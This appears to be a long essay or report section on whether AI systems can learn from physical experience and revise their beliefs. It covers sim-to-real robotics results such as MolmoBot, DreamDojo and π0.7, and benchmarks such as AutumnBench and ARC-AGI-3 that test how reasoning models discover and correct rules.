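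Both people and computer programs can get around a finite stock of ideas by building new hypotheses out of old parts. A program that searches through formulas, for example, can generate an unlimited number of them from a few symbols. People, however, also work in a world that keeps producing results their ideas do not cover, and they are free to start measuring something new.

It is uncertain whether skill at discovering invented rules carries over to natural ones. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that an AI company could find out from inside a data centre. He argues that researchers could not tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. This is his answer to the suggestion that they could develop a method that learns almost instantly on contact with the real world and so needs little knowledge in advance.

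This is a good objection to relying only on simulated tests, but a method chosen in simulators might still happen to work well outside them, and a modest number of physical tests could show whether it did. Reed is also concerned mainly with business, politics and war, where the missing information is what other people want, which a simulator of friction does not need to model.

### The case for learning from experience

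In their influential paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, leading reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI is running out of human data that can still improve the best systems, and that imitation cannot take a system beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act directly on their surroundings, receive rewards based on the measured consequences of their actions, and plan by predicting those consequences. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

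Silver and Sutton also see limits in simulators. They say earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, but never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. However, much of what they count as experience doesn't have to be physical.

Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The checker applies the actual rules of formal proof, so AlphaProof practised on the real task rather than a simulation of it, as does an agent that practises on real software. An agent could also learn continuously without a body, for example by maintaining a piece of software for years.

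The need for physical experience is clearer when the reward depends on a physical fact. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on climate change could take its reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. For an agent seeking a stronger material, however, they suggest measurements from a materials simulator. That reward is only as good as the simulator, and a search may exploit the simulator's errors, as happened with Punch's carbon atoms. Someone would have to make the material and pull it apart to find out whether it was strong.

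Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that cannot test its ideas against the world would become an echo chamber of existing knowledge, including its mistakes. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have reasoned in Newton's terms. They argue that people got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles.

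The history of Newton's theory supports part of this. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference. A simulator written from Newton's law would never have shown this discrepancy. Overturning the theory therefore took physical evidence, but Einstein could use observations that other people had recorded without intervening on Mercury. An agent needs its own physical experience only when the records contain no such anomaly, or when they contain one that fits several explanations.

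Physical experience is also slower and more expensive to gather than digital experience. At the meeting Harris describes, the physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, but that even a harmless physical experiment takes time and money. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning suits areas where an agent can learn from small mistakes before it makes a large one.

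### A world larger than the learner

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) gives a reason to think that no amount of training would make revision unnecessary. A learner that cannot store the right response to every situation has to approximate, and the best approximation changes with its circumstances. A robot that pushes a block every second can treat friction as constant, but it needs a different model if it starts leaving the block overnight between pushes.

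More computing power does not remove the difficulty, because the computer is part of the world too. An agent with an exact model of its surroundings would need to model itself in full, and MIRI points out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* builds on this idea by studying agents that are limited, whatever their capacity, because they are embedded in their environment. In an artificial test of how well agents keep adapting, the usual nonlinear deep networks struggled, while simpler linear ones did better as they grew.

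The big world hypothesis supports learning during use, which most current models do only in context. It is less clearly an argument against games. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any player to store the best move for each, so it is a big world in Javed and Sutton's sense. But its rules fit on a page and never change. Go players can therefore keep practising how to improve their approximations, but they get no practice at discovering unknown properties of the stones.

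The hypothesis also implies that any simulator of the physical world leaves something out, but how much this matters depends on the task. A simulator that omits the effect of resting time may work well for a robot that never lets the block rest for more than a second.

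## Do skills learned in simulation work on real machines?

Robotics researchers can measure how much a simulator's omissions matter by running a controller trained in simulation on a physical machine. Several groups reported in 2026 that robots trained in simulation could handle objects they had never encountered.

A success rate doesn't show how the robot succeeded. The robot may have a skill that works across a wide range of conditions without adjustment. It may estimate a quantity such as friction from the last few moments and adjust. Or it may discover that its model of the object is wrong and revise that model. The first two are enough for sim-to-real transfer, but belief revision requires the third.

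### How sim-to-real transfer works

Engineers start by entering a description of the robot into a physics program: the shape and mass of each part, the limits of the joints, how the motors respond and where the cameras are. They add objects and rules for what happens when surfaces touch. Even a careful description contains errors, since a motor may weaken as it warms up or a camera may sit slightly crooked.

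Domain randomisation deals with such errors by changing the simulator's settings throughout training. A controller that works in thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations is more likely to work in the real world. *MolmoB0T* (2026), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applied this method to a robot arm. It varied the lighting, surface textures, friction, the objects' inertia, joint damping, camera positions and the arm's starting pose, and added small errors to the arm's movements.

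The controller then has to learn the task. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the controller practises in many copies of the simulation at once. In another, a planning program works out the movements using the exact position of every object, which it reads from the simulator. A neural network then learns to imitate those movements using only what the robot's cameras would show.

Finally, the engineers load the controller onto the robot. Researchers call the transfer "zero-shot" if the controller gets no further training on real data. Otherwise, the engineers may train it a little more on real recordings, or measure the real machine and correct the simulator.

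The 1 kg block from the friction example shows what a robot can and cannot learn from randomisation. A two-fingered gripper that squeezes the block with force N per finger can lift it by friction only if 2 × μ × N is at least 9.8 newtons. If μ is 0.4, each finger needs to squeeze with about 12.3 newtons. If the real μ is 0.3, each finger needs about 16.3 newtons, so the block slips out of a 12.3-newton grip.

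A controller that practised on values of μ from 0.3 to 0.9 could learn to squeeze with 17 newtons every time. It would lift every block in that range without finding out anything about the block it was holding. The same grip might crush a strawberry, so a robot that handles fragile, slippery things has to detect slipping and respond to it.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI gave the best-known early demonstration in October 2019, with a humanlike robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary solving program chose which faces to turn, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation moved the fingers. Training began with one fixed set of conditions, and the software widened the range of settings, such as the cube's size, whenever the network did well enough. The network accumulated the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice.

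On the real hand, it solved the cube in 20% of attempts when the scramble took 26 turns to undo, and in 60% when the scramble took 15. It could still manipulate the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied two fingers together, although it had never trained with either.

To test how the network adapted, OpenAI's researchers also ran simulated attempts in which they erased its memory of recent events or changed the physics partway through. The hand slowed down, then regained speed over the next several moves. The researchers could also estimate properties such as the cube's size from the network's memory. So the network had learned to identify which variant of the simulation it was in, as it should according to the closed-rules argument. The tests did not show whether it could discover an effect that the simulator had no setting for.

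In 2021 OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company had closed its robotics team and cited a lack of data in robotics compared with other fields.

### Why walking transferred before handling objects

Walking robots made the move from simulation more easily. In 2020 researchers at ETH Zurich and their colleagues reported training a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on simulated ground that was always rigid. The real robot walked through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. In 2021 another group trained a smaller four-legged robot to use its own recent movements to estimate the combined effect of quantities such as friction, the load on its back and the strength of its motors. It adjusted its gait within a fraction of a second. Like OpenAI's hand, this robot was estimating things that the simulator had varied.

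Walking depends in large part on the robot's own body, which its makers can measure. It also tolerates errors in how the simulator models contact with the ground. If a foot's sideways push is 0.3 times its downward force, the foot will hold on any surface with a friction coefficient μ above 0.3, so the simulator's value doesn't have to be exact. A robot that places one foot badly can often recover with the next step.

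Almost every object a robot handles differs in weight, friction and stiffness. An error of a millimetre can stop a plug from entering its socket, and some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. Cloth and cables are even harder to handle because they can take so many shapes. *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which contact, friction and deformation remained difficult to simulate accurately even after researchers had fitted the simulator to real measurements.

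Developers are now working on these problems. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a post on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, describes a shift in focus from walking to handling objects at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, Texas, in November 2026. Examples include aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts. Nvidia's Isaac Lab 3.0 simulation software can now model cables and cloth with a physics engine called Newton, and one demonstration shows a strawberry deforming in a robot's grip. The company MicroAGI uses the software to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables, and has automated building and calibrating the simulation.

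These tools let a robot practise with more effects, but people or their software still have to notice any that are missing.

### An arm trained without real demonstrations

Ai2's MolmoBot, released in March 2026, is strong evidence that simulation alone can teach a useful handling skill. Ai2 used planning programs to generate 1.7 million simulated demonstrations of robots moving objects and opening doors, drawers and cabinets. It started with a model already trained on ordinary images and text, then trained it to imitate these demonstrations, using no data from real robots.

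The team then tested it on picking up objects and putting them down elsewhere in four real settings at two institutions. It succeeded in 95 of 120 trials (79.2%). π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 47 of 120 (39.2%).

*MolmoB0T* attributes the difference to the data, but the model's design seems to have mattered at least as much. The team also trained a network with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on the simulated demonstrations. It succeeded in 46.5% of trials, about 7 percentage points more than π0.5 but 33 points less than MolmoBot's own design.

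A version of MolmoBot that specialised in doors opened 77.7% of them in simulation, but in nine trials on real doors it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults interfered with these trials, so they are weak evidence of how well the skill would transfer to a robot that was working properly. The team limited itself to rigid and jointed objects because it could not simulate soft ones or complicated contact accurately enough.

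It is also unclear which kinds of variety helped. In The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*, Ranjay Krishna of Ai2 says the gap between simulation and reality shrinks as developers greatly increase the variety of environments, objects and camera conditions. When the team tested this for picking up objects, more demonstrations helped, but more environments made little difference. More types of object improved performance in simulation, but the benefit on the real robot soon levelled off. Each version had only 30 real trials, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

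MolmoBot responds to failure because its demonstrations included missed grasps followed by new attempts, and the team gave these moments extra weight in training. But the version used in the 120 trials receives only the current camera images and one set from about half a second earlier. If a bottle slips from its gripper, it can reach for the bottle again, but several seconds later it has almost no way to remember that the bottle is slippery.

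### Simulators built from real scenes

Another way to narrow the gap is to simulate the robot's actual workplace. World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, calls its method "real-to-sim-to-real". According to its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), the company first records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and people demonstrating the task. It reconstructs these as a simulation, then varies the clutter, lighting, physics, object positions and camera angles. The robot trains in these simulations before returning to the real task.

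World Labs says that robots have learned complex handling tasks this way "with zero real-world training data" and have then worked reliably for hours. It also says that the simulations predict which controllers will do better on real hardware. These are the company's own claims about early results. The claim of zero real-world data is true only in a narrow sense. The robot does not train directly on recordings of the real task, but it benefits from the physical information in them because the simulation is built from real measurements, including demonstrations.

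The method does let developers revise the model. In a box-packing example, World Labs ran the same sequence of movements in the simulation and on the real robot and compared the results. If the real box slid further than the simulated one, that would be an anomaly, and the developers could correct the friction or add an effect they had left out. The people and software that build the simulator would revise the model, and the robot would train on the corrected version in the next round.

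### A simulator learned from human video

Nvidia's DreamDojo is a video model with no hand-written rules of physics. It takes a picture of a scene and a series of robot movements and generates the frames that should follow. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks, then on a smaller amount of data from the robot it was to simulate.

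Ordinary video doesn't record the forces or joint movements that caused what it shows. The researchers trained a second network to compress the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers. It had to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and those numbers, so the numbers came to represent the movement. DreamDojo used these numbers in place of recorded actions, then learned from robot data to respond to the robot's real commands.

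Developers can use such a simulator to compare controllers without running each one on a robot. The team tested different versions of a fruit-packing controller in 20 real scenes and in DreamDojo's simulations of those scenes. The real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.995, so the simulated results showed which versions were better. The simulated success rates were often too high, however, because DreamDojo was poor at producing subtle failures. It also simulated uncommon actions, such as slapping, poorly. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the correlation comes from a single task.

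The team also had DreamDojo predict the results of movements proposed by five versions of the controller, and a separate model picked the most promising one. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with picking a proposal at random. Players of the Virtual Tools game also imagine an action before trying it, but they then learn from the actual result. The fast version of DreamDojo used for planning takes in only the last 12 frames, about a second of video, and its parameters stay fixed, so it has little chance to learn from an unexpected result.

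Dong and colleagues, from three American universities and the Toyota Research Institute, provide an outside check on the approach, though they tested Cosmos 3, a newer Nvidia video model, rather than DreamDojo. They trained it on 300 to 30,000 hours of first-person video and had it predict the next 16 frames from one frame and the person's movements. They measured how far the predicted outlines of the hands and objects overlapped the real ones. A perfect match would score 1, but the measuring method could reach only about 0.9.

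After 10,000 hours of video, the model scored 0.78 for hands and 0.51 for the objects they were handling. In one example, it put the hands almost exactly in the right place, but the paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. Dong and colleagues estimate that with unlimited video of this kind, the scores would level off at about 0.80 and 0.57. Making the model four times larger raised the estimated limit for objects by only 0.034. A training method that concentrated on moving objects raised the object score at 30,000 hours from 0.527 to 0.546.

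The estimated limits are uncertain because they depend on a curve fitted to the results, and the evaluation used only 150 clips. But the researchers' explanation is convincing. How an object responds to a push depends on its mass, friction and stiffness, which a single picture doesn't reliably show. The hand usually hides the point of contact, and cameras don't record force. A person who picks up a closed carton feels immediately whether it is full, but the model had to predict the carton's motion without that information.

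### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but nobody keeps a log of the joint angles and finger forces in ordinary housework, so robotics companies have to create such records. They usually use teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records every movement. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of both an operator's time and a robot's time, and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt.

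Teleoperation data takes a long time to collect. For its earlier model, the electronics company Xiaomi collected 338 hours of teleoperation for taking apart Lego and 400 hours for folding towels, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026). One operator working 40 hours a week would have needed more than four months to record both tasks. The data may also cover few homes and objects, and movements recorded on one arm may not suit another with different joints.

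*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a way to avoid part of the problem. People used handheld grippers in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites while cameras recorded their movements, producing more than 100,000 hours of data without a robot. Xiaomi trained a model on this data, then on about 10,000 more hours, including more than 7,200 from its own robots, to adapt it to robot bodies and to instructions phrased the way people speak.

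Even 100,000 hours is little data compared with the text used to train large language models. A narration of all of it at 150 words a minute would contain 900 million words, while those models train on trillions. Words and movements don't carry the same information, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

More gripper data raised the model's success rate when Xiaomi tested it on four tidying and packing tasks in places that were not in its training data. The model succeeded in 26% of attempts without the gripper data, 53% with 2,500 hours of it and 75% with 20,000 hours of it.

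The company then taught the model four new tasks and compared it with π0.5. Each model had ten trials per task after training on an average of 9 or 36 hours of demonstrations for each. ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) gives the company's success rates:

| Task | Xiaomi, 9 hours | π0.5, 9 hours | Xiaomi, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
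| Refilling a printer | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Loading laundry | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Packing a box | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

One more failure in ten trials lowers a score by 10 points, which is enough to explain why Xiaomi's model seemed to get worse at refilling a printer after four times as much practice. Ai2 and Xiaomi did not make π0.5, but their tests of it were not neutral because each used it as a comparison for its own model.

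Nvidia reports still higher figures for GR00T 2, the robot model it introduced at the November conference. Docca writes that it succeeded in 71% of attempts on average across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and in 95% after five. With no demonstrations, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once. This last measure is lenient, because a robot with a 10% chance of success per attempt would complete a task at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. GR00T 2 learned from robot data and human recordings, including 100,000 hours of first-person video, so these figures do not measure what simulation can achieve alone.

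With both models, the robot learned a new task from the new demonstrations. If Xiaomi's robot cannot refill a printer, people can record several hours of the right movements and train it again, but a person has then worked out what the robot should do differently.

### Was the air-fryer task new?

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, was trained on an unusually varied collection of physical recordings, including demonstrations from many robots, video of people, and earlier robots' own attempts and failures, along with material from the web (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). Its developers labelled attempts by speed, quality and whether the robot had made a mistake. In use, the software always sets these labels to the highest quality and no mistakes, so the model can learn from poor attempts without copying them.

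The company reports that π0.7 matched its earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts on a pair of industrial arms, although the company had collected no folding data on them. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports an 80% success rate, which the company says equals that of experienced human operators controlling those arms for the first time. The model learned the skill from recordings of other robots folding laundry, so this is transfer between machines.

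The company cites π0.7 loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as evidence that the model can combine familiar skills to perform a new task, but this claim is disputed. Its researchers searched the training data and found only two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some recordings from DROID, a public collection of robot data. The Decoder points out that the DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which looks much like the sweet potato task.

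Physical Intelligence replies that the recorded episodes were "quite different" from what its mobile robot had to do. It concedes that with so much data nobody can be sure which tasks are truly new, and argues that generalisation means recombining known pieces. The difference between recombining known pieces and doing something truly new hardly matters to someone who wants a sweet potato cooked, but it matters more for predicting what the robot will do with an appliance unlike any in its recordings.

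The robot also failed at the task on its own, but it succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues can then use this coaching to train a higher-level part of the system to give the same instructions, after which the robot can work alone. Because the person supplied the plan, the result is better evidence that the robot can follow instructions than that it can work out how an appliance operates.

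Another of the company's experiments comes closer to testing whether the robot can depart from its training. In the recordings, robots always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much better than earlier models, which tended to repeat what they had seen. However, it changed its behavior because it was instructed to, not because the trained behavior had failed.

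A stronger test would use an air fryer with a hidden catch that the robot has to press before the drawer will open. The robot would pull, feel the drawer hold, and have to try something other than pulling harder. If it later pressed the catch first on the same machine, it would have changed its model of how the drawer opens. To do that, a robot needs to remember the failed pull. The part of π0.7 that controls its movements receives at most six past frames, a second apart. Docca mentions another system, RoboTTT, that can use about a thousand times more visual and movement history than other leading models. That much memory could hold the whole attempt, but the robot would also have to draw the right conclusion from it. Some developers now give that task to general reasoning models.

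## Do AI models test and revise their beliefs as people do?

Researchers have mostly tested how reasoning models experiment by giving them computer games and simulations whose rules they have to discover. Such tests are weak evidence of how a model would deal with a jammed drawer or a faulty sensor, but they let researchers give people and models the same problem and check each player's ideas against the actual rules. In October 2025, people easily beat the leading models in such tests. By September 2026, one model could finish every public game in a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, with the right harness.

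### Exploring without a goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which tests whether players learn how a world works and not just how to win in it. It has 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid. In some of them plants grow or sand piles up, and others resemble arcade games. The player first explores with no score or set time limit, and can press an arrow key, click a square, wait, or reset the world to its starting state.

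When the player chooses to move on, it faces one of three tasks: working out what is in a hidden part of the picture, noticing when one of the rules changes, or rearranging part of the grid to match a target. It knows in advance which kind of task is coming but not the details.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than every model in every world and on all three tasks. The researchers describe the human scores as near-optimal and say the models frequently failed.

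However, this comparison favours people. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score was the 80th percentile of their results. The researchers chose that percentile because many online participants make little effort. If a problem is marked right or wrong, the human score is perfect even when only five of the 20 people solved it. Each model had one attempt. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

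People and models also explored differently. People used the reset button at least once in every world. Claude 4 Sonnet never used it in 31 of the 43 worlds, while o3 never used it in only three. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done just before it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models.

A player who resets can repeat an experiment with one thing changed, much as the Wrights changed one feature of a model wing at a time. Waiting shows what the world does by itself. If a plant grows after a player clicks on it, the click may have caused the growth, but a player who has already waited and watched knows whether the plant would have grown anyway.

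The models seldom waited, and their written reasoning suggests that they treated experiments mainly as clicks and key presses. But the difference in waiting is hard to measure because the human version ran in real time and recorded any pause to think as waiting, while the models' version stood still until they acted. Warrier and colleagues suspect that people used resets to test hypotheses, but acknowledge they have not shown that resetting caused the higher scores.

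### From 0.5% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is also a set of games on coloured grids, but the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Each game has several levels, and later levels add new rules or combine earlier ones. In the game BP35, for example, clicking a green support removes it, and gravity sometimes pulls the player upward. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a model that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

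The foundation says people can solve all the games. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, the foundation reported that Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

Astra's parameters were the same in both tests. The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and lets the model carry notes from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps more of the model's earlier reasoning and compresses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI designed these features, so the foundation treats the standard harness score, 62.7%, as the figure to use when comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter score, 99.9%, is a better guide to what Astra can do with software built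 for it.

Records of the 25 public games suggest why memory made such a difference. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) report in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* that Astra finished 12 of these games with the standard harness and all 25 with the Provider Adapter. They also found that Astra later abandoned or misremembered 55 of the 221 rules it had correctly recognised with the standard harness, compared with 4 of 132 with the Provider Adapter.

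If a player discovers on move 40 that green supports disappear but forgets to write it down, it may have to discover this again on move 400. The comparison is rough, because Astra's public record with the Provider Adapter contains much less evidence of what Astra understood. But it is consistent with the idea that Astra could already work out most of the rules and had trouble remembering them.

### People and models playing the same games

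Scores alone do not show whether a player who keeps pushing a block is testing an idea, carrying out a plan or clinging to a mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore paid people to think aloud while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. An on-screen message reminded players to keep talking if they fell silent for about ten seconds. The researchers compared 144 completed games by 64 people with 250 public records of models playing the same games, 100 with a simple interface and 150 with more elaborate harnesses.

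GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, including marking when each player first understood a rule and the purpose of each stretch of play. The researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 97 of 100 labels for understanding and all 30 for purpose.

People and models both guessed at unfamiliar rules by drawing on familiar things. One person thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. A model compared another game to peg solitaire. Such analogies appeared in 26% of the human games and 22% of the successful games by models with three of the harnesses. In both groups, about 49% of the actions meant to gather information tested a specific hypothesis.

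Exploration without a hypothesis made up 41% of people's information-gathering actions, compared with 11% of the models'. For example, one player said they did not know what some purple objects were and clicked on them to find out. Most of the BigTrak students had also explored this way before they found the rule. This kind of exploration can be slow, but it may reveal an effect the player would never have thought to test.

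The gap may be smaller than it appears, because 36% of the models' information-gathering actions were labeled as mixed, a category that could include more exploration without a hypothesis. Almost no human actions were labeled this way.

People also described rules more loosely than the models did. Half of the human games included a description that left out details, such as a remark that an enemy "follows" the player, compared with 14% of the models' games. One model recorded the five rows that a patrolling enemy visited and worked out that its round trip took eight moves. Such precision works well on a small grid with exact rules, but Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests use worlds too complicated to describe exactly, where a player has to choose which details to leave out.

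Models with harnesses also recognised rules sooner, on average 24 actions after a rule first took effect, compared with 91 for people. But the researchers had told people that talking in detail mattered more than speed, and people may have understood some rules before they mentioned them.

### Giving up a wrong belief

In the human games, Liu and colleagues found 15 cases in which a player accepted a wrong explanation of a rule. Players later corrected 11 of these explanations (73%). One player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, but later found that clicking the shape's white end was enough and explicitly took back the earlier explanation. In 119 successful games by models with harnesses, the researchers found 593 wrong explanations, of which the models corrected 451 (76%).

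The two rates are similar, but 15 cases are too few for a close comparison. If they are a fair sample, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. The models also recorded about five wrong explanations per game, compared with one in every ten games for people. Part of this difference is probably because the models wrote notes and code full of definite claims, which are easy to check, while people often said only that they did not understand (79 times, compared with 29 for the models).

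The selection of games matters even more, because Liu and colleagues included only people who finished a game, and the model figures also come from successful games. A player who refused to give up a wrong idea, got stuck and quit would not be counted in either rate. Both rates are therefore likely to be higher than they would be among everyone who tried.

AutumnBench, which tested older models, gives a less favourable picture. In the hidden-picture task, the models sometimes recognised that what they saw contradicted a rule they had learned while exploring, but still used that rule to choose their answer. Warrier and colleagues illustrate this with a model's written reasoning, which shows that the mistake happens but not how often.

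In April 2026, Ríos-García and colleagues reported the largest study of the problem, with more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on scientific tasks in eight fields. In one task, the agent had a small simulated sample of liquid and had to identify the metals dissolved in it by adding chemicals, heating it and testing the colour of a flame. In another, it measured the resistance between points in a hidden circuit to work out how the parts were connected. One field used a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip, but the others relied on simulations, calculations and stored data.

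The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mark how they were connected. In 68% of the labelled runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test. Refuting evidence led it to change a belief in 26% of runs, and it ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%.

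The 68% and 74% figures are shares of runs, not of individual pieces of evidence or mistakes. A long run counts toward the 68% even if the agent ignored only one result, and the 74% can include runs that had no reason to contain a refutation because the first hypothesis was correct. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on tasks that mostly required following a known procedure and in 60% of runs on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses. Even 60% is high for work in which each result is supposed to guide the next step.

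Ríos-García and colleagues did not label people doing the same tasks, so these figures cannot be compared with a human rate. People also discount evidence; for example, the biologists in Dunbar's laboratories at first blamed their methods for most unexpected results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all the models' runs, including its own, but in a check on 25 runs its labels agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

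The low success rates on the hardest tasks do not depend on these labels. On the broadest versions of the metal-identification task and of a similar task with unknown molecules, even the best combination of model and harness scored below 60%. The agents were also inconsistent, and in both fields their chance of succeeding on all of four to six separate attempts was below 5%.

Refusing to revise a hypothesis may not be the most common reason AI models fail at discovery tasks. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, sorted the failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on two sets of simulated discovery tasks. In about a quarter of the failures, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept it anyway. In the tasks about altered physical laws, it more often made claims that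 its data did not support. In the tasks about enzymes, its most common mistake was considering too few ideas.

### Why the harness mattered in one test and not another

Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that better harnesses alone cannot fix these failures. They built a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation the model explained, the task and its difficulty for 30.1%, and the choice of harness for 1.5%.

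The public ARC-AGI-3 games seem to show the opposite. Liu and colleagues' records include the same models playing with different harnesses, including Schema, which has the model write a program that reproduces how the game behaves:

| Model | Harness | Levels completed (of 183) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simple interface | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | 182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 137 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 183 |

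Liu and colleagues did not control how much computing each system used, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a slightly lower effort setting in some of the Schema games. Schema's developers also built it for this test and could study the public games. Even so, the rise from 48 levels to 182 is too large to dismiss.

The two findings are compatible because Ríos-García and colleagues compared very similar harnesses. With ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in one stream of text. With the other harness, it sends the requests in a fixed format. Both add each result to the conversation and prompt the model for its next step, and neither keeps a list of rival hypotheses or checks a new explanation against old results. The three models differed greatly in ability, so they would account for most of the variation in this comparison, however much a better harness might have helped.

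As a more drastic form of help, they started new attempts partway through an earlier successful run, so that the agent could see the steps already taken. One or two good steps were often enough in routine tasks, but in the harder tasks the agent improved only when it was given nearly the whole solution. A good start therefore did not teach these models to finish an investigation well. But the agent still had to decide for itself whether to check its ideas, whereas a harness can make it check them after every experiment.

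Tests on the same simulated worlds suggest that the kind of harness matters. EvoSCM, the harness from Zhao and colleagues that keeps several rival causal models, raised GPT-5.5's average score for explaining unfamiliar physical laws from 52% to 75%. Harnesses that rewrote the model's instructions or saved lessons from earlier attempts did not raise the score above 52%. Explicit hypotheses evidently helped the model more in these tests than general advice about how to work.

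### Revision by procedure

Several groups reported in 2026 that a harness can make an unchanged model revise its beliefs more reliably. In EvoSCM, each hypothesis is a causal graph with a set of equations, so it predicts a definite result for any experiment. After a wrong prediction, the model describes what the hypothesis failed to explain and then makes the smallest change that might fix it. It can adjust a number, replace an equation, add or remove a causal link, or propose a hidden variable. The harness rejects a revision that explains the latest result but contradicts earlier ones.

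In one simulated world, particles attracted each other with a Yukawa force, which fades faster with distance than an ordinary electric force. By round 9, the agent had proposed that the attraction was inversely proportional to distance. This formula overestimated the force at medium distances, so by round 30 the agent had added a term to reduce it there. By round 59, it had also corrected the formula at very short distances. Yukawa published the idea in 1935, so the model's training data probably included it, but the agent still had to recognise that this force fitted its results.

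Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. When the agent described its hypotheses in ordinary text instead of graphs and equations, its explanation score fell from 75% to 48%. The score fell to 47% when the agent chose experiments at random, and to 63% when it kept only one hypothesis. When the model rewrote its hypotheses without step-by-step rules for revision, the score fell only to 71%. Once the model had precise hypotheses and good experiments, it could do much of the revising without detailed instructions.

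*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different harness, which deals with rules that stop being true. The agent records claims of the form "if this condition holds and I do this, that will happen". A surprise prompts each claim, which must then pass further tests in other episodes before the agent may use it in a plan. If later results contradict the claim, the harness narrows it to the cases where it still holds, suspends it or retires it.

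In one simulated household task, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to cool a mug. Without learned rules, it tried to use the fridge from across the kitchen. The program returned a message that nothing had happened, but the agent never worked out why and ran out of moves. With EvoBelief, the agent had already learned from cooling bread and lettuce that it had to stand at the open fridge, and it finished the task in ten moves.

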